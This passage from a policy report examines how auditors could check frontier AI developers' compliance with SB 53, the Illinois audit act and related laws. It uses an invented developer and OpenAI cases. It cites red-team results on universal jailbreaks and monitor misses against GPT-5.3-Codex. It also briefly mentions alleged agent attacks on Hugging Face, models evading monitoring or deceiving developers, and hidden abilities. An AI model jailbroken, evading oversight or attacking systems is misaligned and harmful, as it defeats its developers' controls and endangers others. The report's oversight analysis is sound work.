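2. Establish who must do what, and when. Under SB 53, deploying means making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Calder may therefore send a model to outside testers before the review. The act does not define "extensively". Calder's figure of 200 employees can be checked, but it ignores automated use. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, the state alleges that hundreds of AI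 agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A small team could run that many agents without reaching Calder's limit.
3. State the internal control that should ensure the duty is carried out. Calder's deployment software blocks every release until the committee's secretary enters a decision, though two executives together can override it in an emergency. OpenAI has a comparable committee. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. An auditor there would also want a control over rejected advice, such as a rule that leaders give written reasons.
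4. List the evidence that the control would leave if it worked. For Calder this includes a dated risk assessment, committee papers and minutes, a recorded decision, and logs of deployments and overrides. With the list drawn up beforehand, the auditor will notice if a record is missing.
5. Choose a test. The simplest compares the time of the committee's decision with the time the first customer gained access. With ten releases an auditor can check them all, whereas thousands would call for sampling.
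6. Fix in advance what counts as a material deviation. Once a problem has come to light, the company will want to call it minor, and an auditor whom the company pays has a reason to agree.

The steps produce a table like this one for Calder:

| Audit criterion | Evidence | Test | Material deviation if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework names the reviewer, the subject and the deadline, for public release and for internal use | Every version in force during the year | Read each version for these elements | An element is missing |
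| Every release went to the committee | Calder's list of releases; deployment and access logs | Rebuild the list from the logs and compare | The committee never reviewed a release |
| The committee decided before the release | Dated decisions; time when access began or passed 200 employees | Compare the times for every release | Calder had not yet found the model to be below every danger threshold, or two reviews in the year were late |
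| The committee reviewed the version that went out | Version identifiers in the assessment and the log | Match them | Calder substantially changed the model after the review |
| The committee considered whether the mitigations were adequate | Papers, minutes, interviews with members | Check which test results members saw and how they handled objections | Nothing shows that they discussed mitigations |
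| Staff can bypass the committee only in an emergency | Software settings; override log | Try to release a dummy model without a decision; examine every override | Staff can bypass the software without leaving a record |

There is some evidence that tools of this sort work in practice. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a matrix showing who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each person, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. Both systems are far simpler than a frontier developer's, and the only outside check was six interviews with experts.

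### Ten releases, one reviewed late

In the audit year Calder released ten models, seven to customers and three to its own staff. The auditor rebuilds the list from the logs and finds the same ten. The committee approved nine of them between two and nineteen days before release. The other, an update to a coding model, reached customers on a Monday, and the committee did not review it until Thursday.

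According to the override log, a product manager had promised the update to a large customer, and two executives used the emergency override to meet the date. Calder had finished its risk assessment the previous Friday and found the model below every danger threshold. On Thursday the committee approved it without changes.

Under the criteria in the table, the late review is a deviation but not a material one. The auditor reports it and concludes that Calder substantially complied with the review duty. The auditor treats the override as more serious because a customer's deadline is not an emergency, and executives who bypassed the committee for a harmless update could do the same for a dangerous one. The override belongs in the report even though nothing went wrong, because the Illinois act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls.

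The audit result would change if Calder had finished the risk assessment on Wednesday, two days after the release, instead of the previous Friday. Calder would then have released the model without knowing whether it was dangerous, and the reassuring assessment would have been luck. That would be a material deviation under the third criterion, even though nine other reviews were on time. Financial auditors often start from a percentage when deciding what is material, because errors in accounts can be added together. Requiring Calder to review only 90% of releases on time would make little sense, because a single release could cause the catastrophe.

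The Illinois General Assembly made substantial compliance and material deviation separate items in the audit report but defined neither term. An auditor could therefore report a material deviation and still find that the company had substantially complied overall. The report would be clearer if the auditor gave a conclusion for each requirement and treated a material deviation from a requirement as ruling out substantial compliance with it.

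### The disputed clause in the Codex case

The second step is difficult if a promise has two plausible readings, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists the harm each level of capability could cause in one column and the safeguards that level calls for in another. For high cyber capability, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the harm column, in a sentence about models that could get around OpenAI's monitoring.

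The Midas Project's reading follows the safeguards column, while OpenAI also applies the condition in the harm column. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, Nolan reports. The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a reader looks for the safeguards in the column that lists them. A second table, on capabilities OpenAI is still studying, partly supports the company's reading. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is rated high in any tracked category. Read literally, that would have covered earlier models that OpenAI treated as high-risk in biology, so the entry probably assumes that the model has already shown long-range autonomy.

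OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model, that it monitored internal use only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the safeguards column applies without conditions, OpenAI probably broke its promise once internal use became large-scale. An auditor would have to find out when that happened, because it may have been before the public launch on 5 February.

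If OpenAI's reading is right, the question becomes whether the model had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to achieve, for example, a serious cyberattack. OpenAI relied on indirect measures such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line work. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that the American testing body CAISI saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. CAISI's experts may have been guiding it, so this does not prove autonomy. An auditor should still ask whether OpenAI's internal experts had seen the result and, if so, why it did not change their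 minds.

An auditor facing a clause that can be read two ways should either settle its meaning in writing before examining the facts or report the result under both readings. The auditor must also establish which version of the framework was in force, because SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and its justification. A developer could therefore revise a promise, release a model under the new wording and publish the revision afterwards.

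### Publishing, following a procedure and achieving an outcome

A duty to publish is the easiest to audit. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, listing, among other things, its release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Anyone can check whether the report appeared on time and contains these items. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. An outsider can check that this summary exists, but not whether it is accurate.

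A later complaint against OpenAI shows the limits of what outsiders can check. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy document that SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it one of three risk tiers for each. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It said that its older Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulations.

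This complaint is stronger than the one about Codex, because the promise is specific and the tiers are missing from the reports. But OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and left them out, in which case it probably failed to publish results that SB 53 requires it to summarise. Or it may never have assigned them, in which case it failed to follow its own procedure. An auditor could find out which happened in an afternoon by asking for the tier decisions and when staff made them.

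Procedures are harder to audit because the evidence is inside the company and because people can complete the required steps without serious thought. Calder's committee could approve ten models on time in five-minute meetings. The auditor would find ten dated decisions but would need the minutes and interviews to learn whether anyone had considered the mitigations. Two competent auditors might disagree about whether the same meeting included enough discussion, since that is a matter of judgment.

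With outcomes, auditors can disagree even if they have all the evidence. OpenAI's 2025 framework promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a highly capable model. For GPT-5.3-Codex the company published a good deal of evidence about its cyber safeguards:

- In 1,375 hours of work, hired testers submitted 21 attempts at a universal jailbreak, a method of getting prohibited answers across a whole set of requests. Six succeeded completely and 14 partly.
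- In another 2,151 hours, testers found 132 cases in which the automated monitor should have blocked something and did not.
- Britain's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Given 200 tries per request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests.

OpenAI concluded that the flaws its hired testers found should not block the release, given the other layers of protection, and promised to fix them. Its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. That may have been reasonable, since the monitor was one layer among several and the company could ban accounts that misused the model. But the framework gives no figure at which a safeguard becomes insufficient, so an auditor could verify every number and still have no criterion for judging the conclusion.

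Waiting to see what happens does not help much either, because severe harms are rare and a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards were adequate. An inquiry is easier after a disaster, but hindsight distorts it. California alleges that the Hugging Face attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. An auditor who visited in June would have had to reach that view before any attack had occurred.

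A good procedure does not prove a good outcome, though auditors may be tempted to treat it as proof. Kim and colleagues examine both procedures and outcomes because each is incomplete evidence on its own, and they acknowledge that their method does not establish that one causes the other. It is reasonable to expect careful committees to release safer models on average, but an auditor can infer little from that about any particular model.

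### When the promise itself is weak

An audit can confirm that a company kept its promises even if those promises were weak. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that companies have to follow their own rules under SB 53, but that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Vague promises and weak promises cause different problems for an auditor.

An auditor cannot test a vague promise. *Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary on the Illinois act from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes a typical example: "we may also solicit external expert input". A company could keep this promise without consulting anyone. The auditor should report that the clause commits the company to nothing, rather than count it as a requirement the company met.

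A company can pass an audit too easily if the auditor tests it only against its own weak promises. OpenAI's 2025 framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53, like the Illinois law, sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework is older than the act, and OpenAI noted that its safeguards also address smaller harms. Still, an auditor who took the criteria only from the framework could pass a company that had ignored a serious danger to 500 people, a gap the auditor would notice by starting from the statute.

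A statute can also be too narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. An auditor who checked incident reports against these definitions might find nothing wrong at a company whose agents had broken into another firm's computers. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for a stronger law in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack.

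The easiest remedy is to set rules for the minimum content of a framework. SB 53 lists ten topics without saying how specific a company must be on each, and Singer and colleagues list the level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make. A regulator could require every commitment to state what triggers it, who is responsible, when they must act, what record they keep and who may grant an exception. Calder's promise already meets most of this standard. Such rules would also reduce the advantage that a vague company has over one that makes specific promises and risks breaking them. But a company could still set a dangerously high threshold, as long as it stated the threshold clearly.

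To catch that, the auditor must judge adequacy as well as compliance, which the draft Great American AI Act would require. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with the law and industry best practices, in addition to the company's own policies. They also want auditors to be free to define their own measures and criteria, and to protect those criteria from gaming.

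The NYU commentary defends Illinois's more modest audit on the ground that experts still dispute how to measure safety. This is a fair objection to a pass-or-fail verdict on adequacy, because if auditors choose their own standards, their verdicts will vary and companies will look for a lenient auditor. The objection is weaker against a reasoned opinion, because experts who disagree about the right threshold for cyber capability can still agree that a framework with no threshold is inadequate. The best arrangement is probably two separate conclusions, a firm one on compliance and a more tentative one on adequacy, so that good record-keeping cannot hide a weak framework.

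Companies need to see the criteria in advance to have a fair chance to prepare, but a company that knows the exact tests can tune its models to pass them. Auditors can reduce this problem by publishing the criteria and keeping the test questions secret.

Adequacy opinions would be more consistent if outside bodies wrote the standards. Under the version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026, a state commission would write two sets. Minimum compliance standards would cover how well a system operates and internal controls, to the extent that state law requires them. Advanced safety standards would cover whether the measures against foreseeable risks are adequate and whether the remaining risk is appropriate. The NYU commentary recommends that other states go further than Illinois and set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate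 framework. But people must first agree on the content of such standards, and standards for frontier models can become outdated quickly.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework can supply

The first of the ten topics in SB 53 is how a developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. Two general documents from 2023 are obvious candidates: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Kim and colleagues describe them as intended mainly for organisations to govern themselves, although certification bodies do audit companies against the ISO standard.

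ISO/IEC 42001 is the more useful of the two for auditing procedures because it consists of requirements. An organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and have its management review the results. The standard also lists controls, including one on meeting the organisation's requirements before deploying a system. At Calder, an auditor could use the standard to check whether the committee's authority is documented and whether management corrected the misuse of the override after learning of it.

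However, the organisation sets its own risk criteria under the standard, so a developer could run an excellent management system while accepting risks that most people would consider reckless. It may also leave out listed controls if it justifies the omission. The organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers, so a certificate may not extend to the research group with the most dangerous models.

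The NIST framework is voluntary and has no pass mark. It groups desirable results under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). One of these results is that someone has determined whether a system's development or deployment should proceed. An auditor can use the framework as a checklist to find subjects that a company's own framework has missed. But NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, and a claim to "follow the NIST framework" means little until someone has turned the relevant parts into criteria with owners, dates and records.

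An auditor could use NIST's list to see what a developer's framework should cover and the ISO requirements to test how the company manages it. Neither document contains a limit on acceptable risk that would settle, for example, whether a jailbreak developed in ten hours should have delayed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. That limit would have to come from a legislature, a regulator or a more specialised standard.

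## Finding a competent auditor and holding auditors to account

A clear limit on acceptable risk is of little use without an auditor who can tell whether a company has stayed within it. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety, but the state names no qualification that would prove this competence. A developer preparing for 2028 will have to work out which skills the audit needs and who has them.

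### Six skills and what fails without them

For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 people with experience of AI assurance, a loose term that covers auditing, evaluation and red-teaming. The interviewees named technology, law and risk management as essential areas of knowledge. Brundage and colleagues ask for expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and for specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. Combining these lists and adding audit method gives six skills.

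| Skill | A task that depends on it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Judging whether test results support a claim about what a model can do | The auditor accepts a low score from a test that never drew out the model's full ability |
| Security | Checking whether an outsider could steal a model or get around its safeguards | The auditor confirms that a security policy exists and misses the way in |
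| Domain knowledge, such as biology | Deciding whether a model's answers would help someone make a weapon | Textbook material looks alarming, or a crucial step looks trivial |
| Governance | Finding out whether the people who approve releases could also refuse them | The minutes are in order, and the auditor never learns that executives ignore the committee |
| Law | Turning a statute or framework into criteria and settling unclear clauses | The auditor tests the wrong promise, or the wrong version of it |
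| Audit method | Establishing that the evidence is complete, sampling it and recording it | The company leaves a release off its list and nobody notices |

Companies have bought security reviews and financial audits for decades, so model evaluation is probably the scarcest of the six. Governance is the easiest to underrate, because anyone can read meeting minutes. Before the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify much of the aircraft on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39% of these employees reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. The documents they signed would not have shown this, so only a skilled interviewer whom they trusted was likely to discover it.

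The fifteen practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed doubted that any one person could have deep expertise in all three of their areas, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists. They also said that it is often unclear at the start what expertise an audit will need. An auditor at Calder, the invented developer, might begin by comparing dates and then discover that the committee had relied on a disputed biology test. The contract should let the auditor bring in a biologist at that point. The practitioners are surely right about this, although they are a small sample and stand to gain if their field becomes a profession.

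### Who could supply them

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models best, but there are very few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Many of the others worked for governments, including more than 100 technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about £66 million a year. The American testing body, CAISI, had a much smaller budget.

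Groves and colleagues cite a much larger estimate, that more than 500 companies in Britain offer AI assurance goods or services and about 80 of them specialise in it. But this estimate covers assurance for every kind of AI, and a firm that checks recruitment software for bias may not know how to test whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities.

Whether a few hundred people are enough depends on what the law requires. If an Illinois audit took 15 people four months, auditing five developers every year would require the equivalent of 25 full-time staff, between about a third and two-thirds of the combined staff of METR and Apollo Research at the start of 2026. That would be a heavy load for two organisations with other work to do, but a wider group could manage it. Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude that auditors could probably cover most developers at the lower assurance levels,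 but could not meet universal demand for the highest ones.

Evaluators also lack experience of this kind of audit. According to a column in The Korea Times (2026), they test models but do not attest to compliance, whereas large accounting firms already audit organisations against stated controls, which is the kind of audit Illinois requires. The accounting firms can hire technical staff, but the column says they have difficulty fitting expertise in frontier AI into a method that satisfies auditing standards. For example, accountants have long-established ways to decide how many invoices to sample, but nobody has settled how many failed jailbreak attempts should reassure an auditor.

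The column adds that many evaluators have research relationships with developers, but it overstates the law in calling this the one arrangement the Illinois statute forbids. The act bars a financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and an unpaid research project is not obviously a financial interest.

Product-testing laboratories are good at repeating a fixed test and documenting the result. They could check a well-defined safeguard, but would be less help in judging whether a committee had thought about its evidence. They would also have to get used to products that change during testing. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models mid-evaluation, which invalidated earlier results. Penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, are better prepared. Some leading developers already pay for conventional security audits,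 although outside review of threats specific to AI is much less developed.

Universities have the largest untapped supply of potential auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors to work on audits part-time for extra income and experience. This could add evaluators faster than any degree course. But a student who hopes for a job at the audited company has a conflict of interest, and term dates do not fit well with model releases.

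No single supplier covers everything in the table, so consortia will probably carry out the first audits. Illinois allows this, because an auditor can show competence through experience of employing or contracting people with frontier expertise. An accounting firm could therefore lead the audit and hire evaluators and security testers for the technical parts. That arrangement suits a compliance audit, but it would make more sense for an evaluator to lead a review of how dangerous the models are, like the one in Anthropic's proposal.

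When a consortium conducts an audit, each member can more easily assume that another has done the checking. Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the scope, the conclusions and the report. They acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, and cite evidence from financial auditing that making lead auditors sign their findings improves results. Illinois requires both a signature and a list of the people involved. Readers can use the list to judge whether the team had enough evaluators or consisted mostly of accountants.

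### California's register of auditors

California has begun to regulate auditors before requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit must first join a public registry run by the state's Government Operations Agency. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers any audit of a company's internal controls for complying with state law.

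According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an earlier version of the bill applied only to audits that a state statute required, and no such statute existed at the time. The final wording also covers voluntary audits. If OpenAI chose in 2029 to have an outsider check its compliance with SB 53, that outsider would have to register. It is less clear whether an Illinois audit would count, since it tests compliance with another state's law but examines many of the same controls.

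To register, an auditor pays a fee and gives the agency:

- its name and contact details;
- the Californian laws it audits against;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable.

Auditors do not have to pass an examination or meet a minimum qualification to register. An auditor can leave the line for accreditations blank if it has none, and it may redact trade secrets from its procedure. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. But a company that advertises itself as a "registered AI auditor" will still sound as though somebody has checked it, and the act requires it to print its registration number on its advertisements.

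The duties after registration are more demanding. The team must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the particular audit, including any specialised expertise, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Its report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the team did not assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access. This is better than Illinois's requirement, which covers only the method and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. The auditor must also keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years and follow rules on independence.

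The act treats licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards as meeting its requirements on independence and competence, and on the contents of the report as long as it covers the right subjects. Those standards also require competence, so an accountant with no knowledge of AI could not lawfully take the job. But the California Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency running the registry, would investigate a complaint, and there is no reason to expect the board to know whether an accountant had misread a test of autonomy.

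The act provides for no routine inspections, so enforcement depends on complaints. Any member of the public may report misconduct, and the act protects an auditor's employees who do so. The agency may then investigate. After giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem, it can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. The act sets no specific penalty for working without registration. Relying on complaints is a weak arrangement because a company is unlikely to complain about an auditor who was too lenient, and outsiders rarely see enough of an audit to judge it. The auditor's own staff are the most likely source of a useful complaint.

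### How SB 813 lost its reward for developers

Under the companion law, SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate a more select group of auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), based on their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods for doing so. By 1 January 2028, a year before the deadline for the registry, the agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The grounds for suspension it must consider include ignoring appropriate standards, misrepresenting facts in a report, keeping poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The chaptered text sets no deadline for designating IVOs.

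The bill changed a great deal on its way to the governor:

1. It began in 2025 as a measure on occupational therapists' records.
2. Legislators replaced this with a plan for the Attorney General to designate private bodies that would certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, a ground on which the developer could escape liability.
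3. An amendment weakened the defence to a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.
4. Later versions dropped the presumption and created a state commission, which by July 2026 was to write both minimum and advanced standards.
5. The final act has no commission. The agency must consider existing standards, with advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

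Under the final act, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. This is better than a presumption, which would have made a certificate valuable mostly for having one, however superficial the assessment. Developers would then have had good reason to look for the least demanding certifier. A court that treats the audit as evidence can ask how thorough it was.

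The change also removed the main reason for a developer to volunteer. Under SB 813, nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, accurately calls the framework voluntary in its press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. StateScoop wrongly describes the two laws as "new audit requirements". Demand will have to come from customers, insurers, government buyers or a later statute that uses the IVOs.

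The loss of the commission matters more than its opponents would admit, because the final act gives California a procedure for recognising good auditors but no standards of its own for them to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce did make a fair criticism of the commission's size. According to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it objected that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and everything else.

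### Virginia studies the question first

Virginia considered licensing IVOs, then decided to study the idea. As introduced, HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for an IVO licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, urged legislators to oppose what it called a broad and mandatory verification regime with no clear evidence that it would better protect the public.

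The version that became law creates no licences. It directs a joint legislative commission to consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what other states do and how much an IVO framework would cost (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). If the commission recommends a framework, it must also judge whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The governor signed HB 797 and its Senate companion, SB 384, after they passed by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), which sponsored California's SB 813.

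The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects Virginia's legislators to take up a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). A licence would be stronger evidence of competence than a place on California's registry if the state tested applicants before licensing them. The federal draft would license IVOs nationally.

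### Is it too early to require audits?

Industry groups have objected to nearly every audit bill on the grounds that the field is not ready. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance told California's Senate Judiciary Committee that the field lacked comprehensive audit standards, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources to do the work. It recommended impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system. When Illinois took up its bill, NetChoice and two other trade groups called the audit requirement premature for similar reasons, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

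All three of the alliance's complaints describe real problems. Mandating audits without standards can also do lasting damage, because the first auditors set the precedents. If they accept thin evidence in 2028, a stricter successor will struggle to explain why the same evidence is no longer enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

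Supporters reply that an auditing profession will not develop until there is demand for it. TechEquity Action, an advocacy group, told the same Senate committee that auditing needs "structure and standards to grow", and Oakland Privacy predicted that people would move into the new market once it existed. According to the NYU commentary, the Illinois mandate should spur this growth, and developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare. There is some evidence that regulation has this effect. Groves and colleagues credit existing and proposed rules, including the EU AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools, with creating demand for assurance providers. However, they describe the growth of the market rather than the quality of the audits, and having more providers does not necessarily mean having better ones.

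The history of financial auditing partly supports both sides. The modern profession developed in the nineteenth century, before there was a complete set of standards, because investors were sending large sums abroad to build American railways and wanted someone to check the accounts. But the United States did not create an independent body to inspect the auditors of public companies until 2002, after the energy company Enron had collapsed with accounts that its auditor had approved.

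The objection justifies starting with a modest audit, but not going without one. An auditor can already check whether a committee met before a release, but requiring the auditor to certify that the release was safe would be premature. Illinois is therefore asking for roughly the right thing, though it should have arranged for someone to examine the first audits. The Business Software Alliance's complaints are less persuasive because it made them in a letter opposing AB 1405, which addresses one of them by setting rules for auditors' conduct. TechNet, another trade group, reasonably objected that SB 813 would add to a patchwork of differing state rules, but some state has to act first.

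### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

The usual way to establish that an auditor is competent is to have another body check. Groves and colleagues distinguish between certification, which recognises the competence of a person, and accreditation, in which an official body assesses an organisation. (Confusingly, people also speak of certifying a company or a product.)

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets out what a certification body must do to be accredited to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. Companies hire these bodies to certify them, and the bodies can seek accreditation from a national authority, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. The requirements include what auditors must know about AI and how much time they must spend on an audit. They add to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for bodies that certify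 management systems of any kind.

An accredited body will probably have sound audit methods and people who understand how organisations manage AI, which covers perhaps two of the six skills. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 would not show that a firm could test a frontier model for dangerous knowledge of biology, because certifying a management system does not require such testing. A developer could reasonably count accreditation in an auditor's favour, but should not take it as proof of the frontier expertise that Illinois requires.

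Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier audits. A basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend). People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let newcomers enter the field. Groves and colleagues also recommend separate tracks. Their interviewees supported accreditation and certification in principle, but disagreed about who should provide them and warned that they might not make auditing consistent or improve its quality. Even an auditor who has shown competence by passing an examination may not do the work properly for a client who wants a favourable result.

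### An auditor of auditors

Someone has to inspect auditors' work to find out how they behave. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse. It would set standards for frontier auditors, accredit them, examine their audits, and fine them or withdraw their credentials for serious failures. Government would approve the standards to give them legitimacy, and the body could pay more than a public agency to attract skilled staff. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments might share the power to appoint and remove board members.

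The accounting board's results show that such a body can find inadequate audits. Its inspectors choose audits mainly for their risk and read the working papers. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, they reported that the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, which is their most serious category of finding. For the four largest American firms, the figures were 26% and 20%.

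These rates overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors choose audits that seem likely to have problems, and a poor audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Still, even the largest firms lacked the evidence to support the opinions they had signed in one of every five audits inspected, despite having detailed standards, licensed staff and two decades' experience of inspections. Investors reading those opinions could not have known this. Frontier auditors will start without such standards, licensing or experience, so their first reports are unlikely to be better supported.

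Inspection also has limits. Brundage and colleagues note that the board has repeatedly criticised auditors for a box-checking approach that can miss systemic problems. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, paid a $50 million penalty after senior staff used stolen information about upcoming inspections to alter past audit work, and other employees cheated in internal training exams. An AI oversight body would need to keep secret which audits it plans to inspect, and be wary of hiring from the firms it inspects.

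The accounting board can read only a small fraction of the audits it oversees. If only five or ten companies need a frontier audit each year, a body overseeing AI auditors could inspect the papers from all of them. Its inspectors could also give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat part of the work, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Inspectors would be hard to find, because they would need the same skills as the auditors and would come from the same few hundred people.

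The threat of punishment can further reduce the supply of competent auditors. An auditor earns a modest fee and has far less money than a developer, so one lawsuit after a catastrophe could ruin it. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will turn down the most dangerous systems, which most need an outside check. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice. This seems sensible provided that someone inspects the auditors' work, since otherwise it would protect careless auditors about as well as careful ones.

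Neither Illinois nor California has such a body, and Brundage and colleagues expect that creating one with legal powers may take time. Until then, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published studies of audit quality. They suggest measuring, among other things, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A funder could test this before the first Illinois audit by giving several teams the same logs, minutes and test results from an invented company, with a few breaches hidden among them, and publishing what each team found.

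## Keeping the auditor independent of the company

A team of auditors could find every hidden breach in such a test and still leave a breach out of its report on a paying client. Whether skilled auditors report what they find depends on their independence. An auditor is independent in fact if only the evidence influences the conclusion, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew of all the auditor's ties to the company would have no good reason to doubt the conclusion.

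Rules on auditor independence have to address circumstances, such as financial ties, because nobody can observe an auditor's motives. A former OpenAI engineer who still holds shares might judge the company fairly, but few people would believe it. An auditor with no other visible ties to a company might still soften a finding because that company supplies half of the audit firm's income.

The appearance of independence matters most when readers cannot check the evidence themselves. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research group, distinguishes assessments that state their facts from those whose conclusions rest on facts the report leaves out. The conclusions in the public version of an Illinois audit will often rest on omitted facts, so readers will have little basis for judging them except the auditor's independence.

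*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, grades auditors by who controls them. From lowest to highest, the grades are self-review, a second team under the same managers, a separate organisation that the auditee pays, and an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable access rights. Most third-party audits of algorithms are in the third grade, as is the Illinois audit. Much other auditing is less independent than that. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor. But about two-thirds of those audits were proposals, so the finding describes research more than practice.

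### How an auditor comes to depend on the company

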